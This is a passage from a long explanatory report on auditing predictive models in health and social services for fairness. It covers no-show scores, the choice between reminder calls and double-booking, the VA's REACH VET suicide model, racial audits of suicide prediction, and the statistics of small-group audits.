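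More basically, the label doesn't distinguish choice from lack of transport or money. Suppose two patients each have a 60 per cent chance of missing their next check-up, one because she has no car and the other because he doesn't think he needs it. The same score is correct for both, but she may need a lift, while he may want to be left alone. If lack of transport is more common in one group, even a perfectly calibrated score will hide a difference in need, much as the cost score did.

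The model's inputs can't show why people defer care. Car ownership was among its most important predictors, but it was measured only as a county average. Ahmad and colleagues caution that a predictor's importance to the model doesn't show that it causes people to defer care, and say that interviews may be needed to learn their reasons.

Ahmad and colleagues propose a simple rule for patients the model leaves out because they had no well-care visit. The rule works for people who have been to Novant for something else, such as an emergency, but it also leaves out residents who have never been there, because Novant has no record of them.

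### How to check a label

The most useful check is to compare the score with a second measure of need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The auditor takes people with similar scores, splits them by group and compares the groups' averages on the second measure. If one group is clearly worse off at the same score, the label probably understates that group's need. The second measure should not have the same flaw as the label. Laboratory results are less likely to share that flaw than diagnoses are, but they exist only for people who had the test.

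For care deferral, insurance claims could show check-ups at other health systems, though not for uninsured patients. Staff could also phone a random sample of patients at each score level and ask whether they had a check-up elsewhere and, if not, why. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. The sample may not need to be very large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 records, balanced by race, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels in the Obermeyer data.

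Software cannot yet reliably replace this work. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit tool designed to determine whether a gap between groups comes from the label or the model. In all 48 test runs where both were at fault, the tool identified only one cause, the model in 21 runs and the label in 27.

The other check is to look for people missing from the data, for example by comparing the number of patients from each neighbourhood with the number of adults who live there. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 adults, and the model covers 8,000 people in the first and 4,000 in the second. In both, 40 per cent of the people it covers miss their check-up, and it flags 65 per cent of those, so a subgroup audit would report a sensitivity of 65 per cent for both. But if nobody outside the data had a check-up anywhere, the model flags 40 per cent of all the adults who went without one in the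 first neighbourhood and only 14 per cent in the second.

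## Whether a flag brings help or harm

A clinic with accurate records and a good label can still treat patients unfairly, because the effect of a score depends on what staff do with it. For example, appointment no-show scores predict who will miss a visit without cancelling. Some clinics phone the patients with the highest scores to remind them. This use is assistive because most patients would want the reminder. Other clinics double-book those patients' slots, assuming they won't come. Schedulers don't intend this as a punishment, but a patient who does turn up may have to wait longer. For that patient, double-booking works like a punitive use, in which a flag leaves the flagged person worse off.

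The choice between calling and double-booking can change which group has a complaint, even if the scores and threshold stay the same. The table uses the counts from the earlier example of a clinic with two groups.

| Use of the flag | Error that hurts a patient | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder call | Needs a call but doesn't get one | 100 of 450 (22%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |
| Double-booking | Attends but has a double-booked slot | 150 of 550 (27%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

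If the clinic makes calls, group B is worse off, because the clinic misses a larger share of the people in group B who need a call. If the clinic double-books, group A is worse off. An auditor therefore has to know what the clinic does with its flags to tell which group is worse off.

American courts have a similar problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges use predictions of who will fail to appear in court to help decide whom to jail before trial and whom to put on supervised release. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services.

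### Double-booking and race

A clinic that wants short waits and busy doctors has good reason to double-book the patients most likely to miss their appointments. Two patients who each have a 70 per cent risk of missing a shared slot will both turn up only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for two patients at 20 per cent risk. But when both do turn up, a patient who kept the appointment has to wait.

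Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2021) at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. Standard scheduling methods minimise a weighted total of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. They do this by putting the patients most likely to miss appointments in double-booked slots or right after them. With the clinic's data, these methods made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than other patients. In a press release, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), INFORMS applies the 30 per cent figure to doctors' offices in general, but the figure comes from one clinic's data.

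Samorani and colleagues removed the gap by having the scheduler minimise the waiting time of the racial group that would otherwise wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients together. This cost the clinic about the same as standard scheduling. The methods they tried that ignored race couldn't achieve both fairness and low cost, which is another reason to doubt that leaving out a protected attribute makes a system fair.

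A clinic could also double-book at random. In the two-group example, patients who attend would then be equally likely to have a double-booked slot, whichever group they are in. But because 60 per cent of all patients attend, both patients in a double-booked slot would turn up 36 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent. More people would have to wait, though the waits would no longer fall mainly on one group.

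Long waits may also lead to more missed visits. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes allegations about a tool from Epic, the records supplier, that used patients' earlier missed visits to predict no-shows. The tool apparently encouraged clinics to double-book low-income patients, who have more trouble arranging transport, childcare and time off work. If the crowded slots led these patients to miss more visits, their scores would rise and clinics would double-book them more often. Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, professors at Case Western Reserve University, argue that this kind of unintentional discrimination may break federal civil rights law.

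Flagel summarises a case study by Murray and colleagues of an American academic health system that refused, on equity grounds, to use no-show predictions to overbook appointments. Its records software came with a no-show model whose inputs included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class". The health system tried targeted outreach instead. Missed visits at 12 clinics fell by an average of 9 per cent from the year before, but there was no control group, so other changes could explain the fall.

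The health system probably lost little attendance by refusing to overbook. Flagel cites three studies of model-guided overbooking, which together provide only very uncertain evidence of any effect on missed visits. This is unsurprising, since double-booking a slot doesn't help a patient get to the clinic. Overbooking may still fill empty slots, which benefits the clinic and patients waiting for an appointment.

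### Reminder calls at MetroHealth

The best evidence that no-show scores can reduce a racial gap comes from MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, Ohio, that serves many patients with low incomes or no insurance. In *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders*, Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues (2023) tested whether live phone calls would help patients who already got automated reminders. They randomly chose which adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15 per cent would get a call.

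The trial ran from January to September 2022. According to Case Western Reserve University's press release *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), schedulers reminded patients of the date and could offer transport or a remote appointment if a patient mentioned an obstacle. The model did not use race or ethnicity. According to Flagel, it had an AUC of 0.80, and the team checked its calibration for Black and white patients before using it.

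| | Live call added | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,858 | 2,982 |
| Missed visits, all patients | 33% | 36% |
| Missed visits, Black patients | 36% | 42% |

Both differences are larger than chance would likely produce. They equal about one fewer missed visit for every 33 patients assigned to a call, and one for every 17 among Black patients. The effect on other patients must have been smaller than the overall effect, so the calls reduced the gap in missed visits between Black patients and everyone else.

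Tarabichi gives a plausible reason for the larger effect. Patients from minority groups had less access to reliable internet and were less likely to use online portals, so automated reminders may not have reached them. These patients were also more likely to answer the phone. The press release describes the result for Black patients as a "36% reduction" in missed visits, but this seems to confuse the reduction with the final rate. The rate fell from 42 to 36 per cent, a reduction of 6 percentage points, or about 14 per cent.

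*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger trial of automated calls at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The trial randomised 59,994 patients with high no-show scores. Among those who got an automated call as well as text messages, 9.6 per cent missed their visit, compared with 11.3 per cent of those who got only texts. The calls let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule. The share of appointments completed rose most among Black patients, which reduced an existing gap.

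In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) found that 21.9 per cent of high-risk patients assigned to a reminder call at the University Hospital of Zurich missed their MRI scan, compared with 22.0 per cent of the control group. Staff called 274 patients and reached 158 of them. Of those they reached, 18.4 per cent missed their scan, compared with 26.7 per cent of those they didn't, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as MetroHealth's 3 points. The comparison was also only partly random, because some control patients came from days when nobody made calls.

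### Epic's no-show model in Texas

The MetroHealth team trained its model on local data. A health system that uses a supplier's model without local training may get much worse predictions. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model, which more than 142 health organisations use, on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas. Its AUC was 0.58, not much better than chance.

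The average prediction was almost exactly right, but individual predictions were too extreme. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.41. If predictions near the average of 23 per cent were correct, a patient with a score of 50 per cent would have a true risk of roughly 33 per cent, and one with a score of 10 per cent would have a true risk of about 17 per cent.

The model's average prediction was also wrong for some groups. For Black patients, the ratio of predicted to actual missed visits was 0.86, so the model understated their risk by about 14 per cent. The ratio was 1.01 for Hispanic patients, 1.05 for white patients, and 1.27 for a mixed group that included Asian and Native American patients and people with no recorded race.

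Because of these ratios, a single threshold can mean that Black patients need a higher true risk than other patients to get a call. Suppose the clinics phone everyone with a score of at least 25 per cent, and each group's ratio is the same at every score. A Black patient would then need a true risk of about 29 per cent to get a call, a white patient 24 per cent and a patient in the mixed group 20 per cent. The real errors vary with the score, so these figures are only a rough guide.

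If the clinics used the scores for double-booking, the same underestimate of risk would protect some Black patients from crowded slots. Correcting the scores would be fairer to Black patients when a flag leads to a call offering help, but it could lengthen their waits when a flag leads to overbooking.

As with the poorer neighbourhoods at UC Davis, comparing sensitivity alone might not reveal the problem, so an auditor would also have to compare actual risk among patients with similar scores.

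### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether using the model is better than calling everyone or calling nobody. Net benefit does this by putting useful and wasted calls on the same scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of people in the group and t the threshold. The formula assumes that the threshold reflects what the clinic thinks calls are worth. If the clinic phones people with a 30 per cent risk but not those with a 29 per cent risk, a call at 30 per cent must be just worth making. Ten such calls reach three people who would have missed their visit and seven who wouldn't, so the benefit of three useful calls must equal the loss from seven wasted ones. Each wasted call therefore counts as 3/7, or 0.43, of a useful one.

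Here are the results for the two-group clinic with t = 0.3:

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Call only patients who score 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.171 |
| Call everyone | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| Call nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the model over calling everyone | 0.07 | 0.10 |

For group A, the first figure is 350/1,000 − 150/1,000 × 0.43 = 0.286, equivalent to 286 useful calls and no wasted ones per 1,000 patients.

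Compared with calling everyone, the model helps more in group B because that group has more low-risk patients whom the clinic can leave alone. This is true even though the model's sensitivity is lower in group B (60 per cent) than in group A (78 per cent). Compared with calling nobody, the model helps more in group A, which has more high-risk patients. A higher net benefit in one group is therefore not in itself a sign of unfairness, because net benefit depends partly on how common the outcome is and partly on the policy used for comparison.

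Net benefit is more useful for comparing policies within each group. The lottery that equalised both error rates in the earlier example would lower net benefit from 0.286 to 0.235 in group A and from 0.171 to 0.161 in group B, because the clinic would skip some high-risk patients in group A and call low-risk patients in group B.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues found much the same with models that predict heart disease and stroke to help doctors decide who should take statins. Training with fairness constraints typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. They also show that if a model is calibrated in every group, and each type of error does the same harm in every group, the same threshold is best for all of them. They assume that the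 label is equally accurate for every group and that staffing doesn't limit the number of people treated.

Someone who objects to the 140 missed patients in group B may really be objecting to the threshold. By setting t = 0.3, the clinic has decided that calling people with a 20 per cent risk isn't worthwhile. If missing a check-up is serious enough to justify a threshold below 0.2, the clinic should call the low scorers in both groups, and sensitivity will be 100 per cent in each. If a missed check-up does more harm in group B, for example because its members are sicker, the clinic may be justified in using a lower threshold for that group.

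In Texas, Agovi and colleagues found that Epic's model was modestly better than calling everyone or nobody, but only at some thresholds between 20 and 30 per cent. At MetroHealth's threshold of 15 per cent, the Texas clinics would have done at least as well by calling everyone. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used the definition of a missed visit from the second version of Epic's model.

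Net benefit can be misleading when a flag helps one group and its errors harm another. When a clinic double-books flagged patients, each correct flag reduces the doctor's idle time, but each wrong flag makes patients wait. A list could have a high net benefit for the clinic even if nobody on it would want to be there. For a punitive use, the auditor should calculate the harm to flagged people separately, without offsetting it against the clinic's gains.

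### Targeting risk or likely benefit

Even for reminder calls, net benefit partly measures the wrong thing, because it counts a call as useful if the patient would otherwise have missed the visit, even if the call changes nothing. At MetroHealth, 36 per cent of patients in standard care missed their visit, and calls reduced this by 3 percentage points. So of every 100 calls, about 36 went to patients who would otherwise have missed their visit, but only about three prevented a miss.

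Liu and colleagues distinguish between two ways of choosing whom to help. In their notation, X is what the organisation knows about a person, Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) is the outcome with help:

- Targeting by risk selects people for whom the expected value of Y(0), given X, is above a threshold.
- Targeting by benefit selects people for whom the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), given X, is above a threshold.

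In the first formula, Y is a bad outcome, such as a missed visit. In the second, it is a good one, such as attendance, so a positive difference means the help works. An organisation that can help only a tenth of the people gets the largest total benefit by choosing those with the largest expected differences.

The two methods select the same people if help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A reminder call that cut each patient's risk by a tenth would prevent seven missed visits per 100 patients at 70 per cent risk and only two per 100 at 20 per cent risk. But people at the highest risk may have problems that a call can't solve. Suppose most high scorers at the clinic lack transport, so a call lowers their risk only from 70 to 67 per cent. Most low scorers just forget their visits, and a call lowers their risk from 20 to 12 per cent.

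With 800 calls, the clinic would prevent 24 missed visits by calling all the high scorers, or 64 by calling 800 low scorers. Targeting benefit instead of risk would also give most of the calls to group B, which has more low scorers. Group A would get about 333 calls instead of 500. But if the clinic called only low scorers, the high scorers, who are the most likely to miss care, would get no help. It might be better to offer them lifts instead of reminders.

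Trials of appointment reminders mostly support targeting high-risk patients. In *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders*, researchers randomised 54,066 patients to one automated reminder or two. Among high-risk patients, 20.5 per cent of those who got two reminders missed their visit, compared with 25.0 per cent of those who got a single reminder three days before. Among all patients, the figures were 4.4 and 5.8 per cent. The second reminder reduced missed visits by a slightly smaller proportion among high-risk patients than among all patients, but it prevented about three times as many per 100 people. Kavanaugh and colleagues also found the largest effect in the riskiest quarter of their patients.

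A pilot at the English trust gave a different result. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* compares the rates of missed visits at one service before and during the pilot. The rate fell from 16.2 to 13.8 per cent among medium-risk patients. Staff called a larger share of high-risk patients, but their rate fell less, from 32.4 to 30.7 per cent. Only the fall among medium-risk patients was statistically significant. The pilot had no control group, so this is weak evidence that calls work better for people at medium risk.

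Targeting by benefit requires data on what happens to similar people with and without help. Past records can be misleading because staff may have chosen whom to help for reasons the records don't include. Liu and colleagues explain that random assignment avoids this problem, but many organisations have never run a trial. They also note that prioritising people at the highest risk fits common ideas about need, even if it prevents fewer bad outcomes. They want organisations to make this choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever builds the model.

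Targeting by benefit is possible in practice. Flagel describes a maternal health programme in India that sends women recorded health messages and uses a model to choose which of them a health worker should call. The model used past data to learn the effects of calls. In a field study of 23,003 women, the calls reduced drops in engagement by about 30 per cent compared with a control group. The study shows that the targeted calls worked, but not how much better they worked than calling the women at highest risk.

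Staff also have to use the recommendations. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended job programmes based on their estimated effect on each person. The caseworkers mostly ignored it.

### Mental health outreach after jail

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, by Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), reports a field trial in Johnson County, Kansas, that directly tested whether outreach works better for people at higher risk. They built a model to predict who would return to jail within a year. The county's mental health team wanted to contact people who had been in jail in the past three years and had a history of mental health needs, about 8,000 at any time, but it could add only 100 people a month to its existing work.

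The researchers suspected that the people at highest risk might need more help than a phone call and a visit could provide. So they randomly divided eligible people into an outreach group and a control group, and selected people from three levels of risk within each. Each month, the team tried to contact 40 people from the top of the high-risk tier, 40 from the middle tier and 20 from the low tier, without knowing which tier anyone was in. The comparison included everyone the team tried to contact, even if it couldn't reach them.

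The effects were largest and most consistent in the high-risk tier:

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect. The evidence for an increase in the use of services is convincing. For arrests and time in jail it is only suggestive, and the fall in jail bookings could easily be due to chance. In the lower tiers, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent. The pandemic began during the follow-up period and changed policing and the outreach. The size of the trial is also unclear, because the paper gives 3,221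 people in the text but 1,523 in the table of group sizes.

Rodolfa and colleagues chose sensitivity as their fairness measure because an error harms people who return to jail without having been offered help. In related work on the people with the highest scores, they found that, among those who returned to jail, the model had selected white people at a rate 50 per cent higher than non-white people. Separate thresholds for each group could remove this gap without making the list less accurate overall. In the two-group clinic, equalising sensitivity made the list much less accurate because the next people to call had a much lower risk. In Johnson County, people near the cut-off probably had similar risks, so swapping some for others had little effect on accuracy.

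Like rearrests, jail bookings depend partly on policing, so the model may overstate the risk of offending among people whom police arrest more readily. When the score triggers offers of mental health care, these people get more of them. If a court used it to decide on detention, the same error could keep them in jail.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Help is harder to defend when it has no measurable effect. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System flags pupils who may not graduate so that schools can support them. According to Liu and colleagues, an observational study of the system suggested weak or no effects on student success. But data can help students when strong support follows. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

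False alarms matter more when flags bring little benefit. Suppose a warning system has the same false alarm rates as the clinic's model, wrongly flagging 27 per cent of future graduates in one group and 14 per cent in another. If a flag brings good tutoring, the extra false alarms mostly mean that some pupils get tutoring they didn't need. If it brings no useful help but leads teachers to expect less of a pupil, the false alarms harm pupils, and future graduates in the first group are more likely to be affected. Equal sensitivity would not make up for this, because correctly flagged pupils would get no useful help either.

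Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a flag, even one described as supportive. Someone also has to check that flagged people get help, that the help works, and that being flagged does not itself harm them.

### Choosing the measure from the action

The fairness measure should depend on what happens to a person after a flag. The auditor can start by asking whether a well-informed person would want to be flagged, and then compare the error that hurts people most:

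| What follows a flag | Who loses from an error | Main comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder, a lift or another offer of help | People who need help but get no flag | Sensitivity |
| Double-booking, monitoring or another burden | People who get a flag by mistake | False positive rate |
| Both help and a burden | Both of the above | Sensitivity and false positive rate, reported separately |

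If error rates differ between groups, the next step is to compare actual risk among people with scores near the threshold. If that risk differs too, one group has to be at higher risk to be flagged, as was probably true for Black patients under Epic's model in Texas, and the health system should correct the score. If actual risk is the same, the gap in error rates may come from how risk is spread within each group. Setting different thresholds would then usually lower net benefit, unless errors do more harm in one group than in another. A better response may be to lower the threshold for everyone if a flag brings an offer of help, or to stop imposing the burden if it brings one.

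This rule works only if the auditor knows how staff use the scores. Alananzeh and colleagues, whose model predicts missed visits at a joint-replacement clinic, call for safeguards so that prediction leads to more support and doesn't restrict access. A hospital that lets each department decide how to use a score needs to audit each use separately or ban harmful uses, as was done with overbooking in Murray and colleagues' case study.

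## Rare outcomes, small groups and limited capacity

Among the outcomes health systems predict, suicide is the closest to what AI companies try to predict about their users. It is much rarer than an outcome like missed appointments, which soon give a clinic hundreds of cases to compare between groups. The largest integrated health system in the United States has fewer than 200 suicides a month among six million patients, and its smaller patient groups may have only a few a year.

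### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide-risk model called REACH VET since 2017. Every month the model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days, and the VA flags the top 0.1 per cent. A coordinator passes each flagged veteran's name to their clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the veteran. According to McCarthy's VA slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, staff had tried to contact 99 per cent of flagged veterans by September 2021, and 89 per cent of those attempts had succeeded.

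The original model was a formula with 61 inputs, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, medication and hospital visits. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied it to all VA patients in five months of 2018. These are the monthly averages:

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
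| Flagged | 3.4 | 6,273 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 176 | 6,270,657 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 179 | 6,276,930 | 6,277,109 |

Positive predictive value was 0.05 per cent, or about one death for every 1,850 flags, and the model missed 98.1 per cent of deaths. Flagged patients still had 19 times the suicide rate of unflagged patients.

The positive predictive value is low partly because the list is long. Even a perfect model that put all 179 people who died on a list of 6,276 would have a positive predictive value of only 179 / 6,276, or about 2.9 per cent. But the list's length doesn't explain the low sensitivity, because there was room for all 179.

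The model also can't score veterans who don't use VA care. According to Harris and colleagues, only 38 per cent of the veterans who died by suicide in 2021 were VA users. If the model flags 1.9 per cent of those users, that is fewer than one in 100 of all veterans who die by suicide. Veterans outside VA care may be at higher risk. Among people who had recently left the military, *Veterans Health Administration Service Use and Suicide Risk After Military Separation* reports 36 suicides a year per 100,000 non-users and 29 per 100,000 users, after adjusting for age.

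### Deaths, attempts and sex

Harris and colleagues also tested the same scores against suicide attempts and deaths combined. Positive predictive value rose to 5.2 per cent and the share of missed cases fell to 85.5 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the combined cases were deaths, so this mostly tests how well the model predicts attempts. Attempts are probably easier to predict from medical records, which often mention earlier ones. Staff may also be more likely to record an attempt by a patient they see often, which would make the model look better than it is.

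Whether a model predicts suicide deaths or suicide attempts affects which sex gets more of the flags. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, cite national figures in which men account for about 80 per cent of suicides, but in their own data from a Massachusetts health system, more women than men attempted suicide. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 79 per cent of the adolescents who attempted suicide were female.

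Suppose a health system has 100,000 men and 100,000 women. In a year, 40 men and 10 women die by suicide, and 200 men and 300 women survive an attempt. A calibrated model of deaths would give men an average score four times as high as women's. A calibrated model of deaths and survived attempts combined would give women the higher average, 0.31 per cent against 0.24 per cent. Both models would be accurate, but the second would tend to move outreach towards women even though men were four times as likely to die by suicide. The health system has to decide how much weight to give an attempt relative to a death.

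### The 2024 investigation

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, reported that REACH VET favoured white men. The Markup published the investigation as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. It also left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to their VA provider.

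Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors. He said divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA official denied that the model prioritised men and said it prioritised whoever was at highest risk (Nextgov/FCW, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024).

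The VA was right that a higher score for men is not in itself a bias, since male veterans have the higher suicide rate. Its defence of leaving out sexual trauma is weaker. Selecting the inputs that most improve predictions across all patients will tend to exclude one that matters mainly for women, because women make up a small share of the patients and a smaller share of the deaths. A better test would be whether women who had experienced sexual trauma died by suicide more often than other women with the same score. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans, a charity, pointed out that many veterans don't report sexual trauma, which would make it look less predictive than it is.

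The VA said it had tested the model for fairness across demographic groups. But it told the Fuller Project that it would release its data on flagged veterans only in response to a freedom of information request.

In June 2025 the VA switched to REACH VET 2.0, so the figures from Harris and colleagues apply only to the old model. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, the new version adds sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. Dropping race does not guarantee equal results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on data from more than 7 million veterans. The summary reports better case identification and "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no figures by group.

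### Effects of the programme

People tend to enter the top risk tier at a bad time and often improve afterwards without extra help, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the programme's effect. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared the change among flagged veterans with the change among veterans just below the cut-off. It then subtracted the same difference, calculated for similar veterans before the programme began.

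By this method, the programme lowered the probability of a documented suicide attempt within six months by about 5 percentage points, or 2 points without adjusting for age and sex. Flagged veterans were also more likely to get a new safety plan (a written plan for coping with a crisis) and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. The researchers found no effect on deaths.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed veterans for longer and again found no effect on deaths. At 24 months, the estimated suicide rate was 8 per cent lower with the programme, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 32 per cent lower to 24 per cent higher. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 per cent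 difference over 12 months, but they had about 250,000. The programme may therefore have a worthwhile effect on deaths that studies have not been able to detect.

They also suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods. If so, men, whom the model was accused of favouring, may benefit less from a flag than women do. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to measure both flags and effects by sex.

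### Suicide prediction by race

In 2021, a team led by Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, published an audit by race of two models that predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. Using data on nearly 14 million visits at seven health systems, the team trained the models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that the 5 per cent of visits with the highest predicted risk included nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7 per cent of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

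Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the AUCs for both models. The table shows the AUCs for the simpler model, along with suicide rates from the full dataset.

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 |
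| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 |
| Race not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 |

The low sensitivities seem to have different causes. Black patients had about a fifth of white patients' recorded suicide rate, so few of them would reach a shared threshold even if every score were accurate. The model ranked Black patients by risk somewhat less accurately than white patients, but still much better than chance. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had nearly the same suicide rate as white patients, but the model could barely rank them by risk. Patients with no recorded race had the highest rate of any group, so a low base rate can't explain why the riskiest 10 per cent of visits included only 27.5 per cent of their suicides, compared with 62.2 per cent for white patients.

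A lower threshold for Black patients would find more cases but also produce many more false alarms. If a clinic flagged the riskiest 10 per cent of Black patients' visits and caught half of the suicides, about one flag in 3,600 would be correct, compared with one in 600 among white patients at the same flag rate. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* warns that separate thresholds could expose low-risk people to unnecessary and intrusive interventions.

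Coley's team suggests several explanations, including poorer access to mental health care, missed diagnoses, and suicides that officials record as accidents. The last would be a form of label bias. Coley also says that current methods maximise accuracy for the whole population, so the largest group influences the model most. The same problem may have kept sexual trauma out of REACH VET.

More data from the neglected group may help. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* reports an AUC of 0.83 for a model built from records at a single Indian Health Service facility. That model predicts attempts as well as deaths, so its AUC is only roughly comparable to Coley's 0.60. Kaiser Permanente also reports that an audit of the model it actually uses in Washington state, which predicts attempts, found no racial or ethnic disparities.

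### How few cases an audit may have

The 65 visits by Black patients in the table overstate how much data there is. In the whole dataset, 768 deaths followed 3,143 visits, so each death counts about four times. If the ratio was the same for Black patients, the half of the data used for testing included only about eight of their deaths. Sensitivity for Black patients at the 10 per cent threshold was 10 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 23 per cent. The gap with white patients is too large to be chance alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

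Josselyn and colleagues had even fewer cases. Their primary-care test set had 112,545 visits, including 3,698 by Black patients, but only one Black patient with a suicide attempt. With a single case, sensitivity can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Their test set for mental health clinics had twelve such patients. They report sensitivities of zero for Black patients in some tests and judge most of their models unfair by the four-fifths rule, though they warn about the small numbers. Their "equalized odds ratio" compares only sensitivity, so it is a test of equal opportunity.

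The uncertainty in a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the outcome, however many others are in the data:

| People with the outcome | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 98% |
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 21 to 79% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 40 to 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 47 to 53% |

An auditor needs about 385 people with the outcome in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 50 and 60 per cent. If 15 per cent of patients miss their appointments, reaching that number takes about 2,600 appointments per group. At the VA's monthly suicide rate, it takes about 13.5 million monthly scores per group. A group that made up 1 per cent of VA patients would need about 18 years to accumulate that many scores.

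Harris and colleagues' results for veterans in contact with the criminal justice system illustrate what such an audit can and can't establish. The model flagged 1.5 per cent of them, about 15 times the overall rate. The paper's monthly averages imply 17 deaths in this group over the five months, 3 of them among flagged patients. That is a sensitivity of 18 per cent (confidence interval 3 to 43 per cent), compared with 2 per cent for all patients. The model's sensitivity is probably higher in this group, but it could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than 20 times as high.

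Small samples can also make a model look fair. In the adolescent study, the AUC was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients, and the researchers concluded there was no statistically significant bias. But the confidence interval for the difference included an AUC 0.06 lower for Black patients. Before calling a model fair, an auditor should decide how large a gap would matter and check that the interval rules it out.

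Some groups are almost entirely missing from validation data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that the validation sample for one existing model had 77,973 patients, none reported as American Indian or Alaska Native.

### Multiple comparisons and overlapping groups

An audit that compares many groups will find some gaps by chance. If a model is perfectly fair and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. But each test then needs much stronger evidence, which makes it even harder to detect a real gap in a small group.

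For outreach, missing a real gap may be worse than investigating a false one. A sensible compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, apply the correction to those, and treat other gaps as leads to check in the next period's data.

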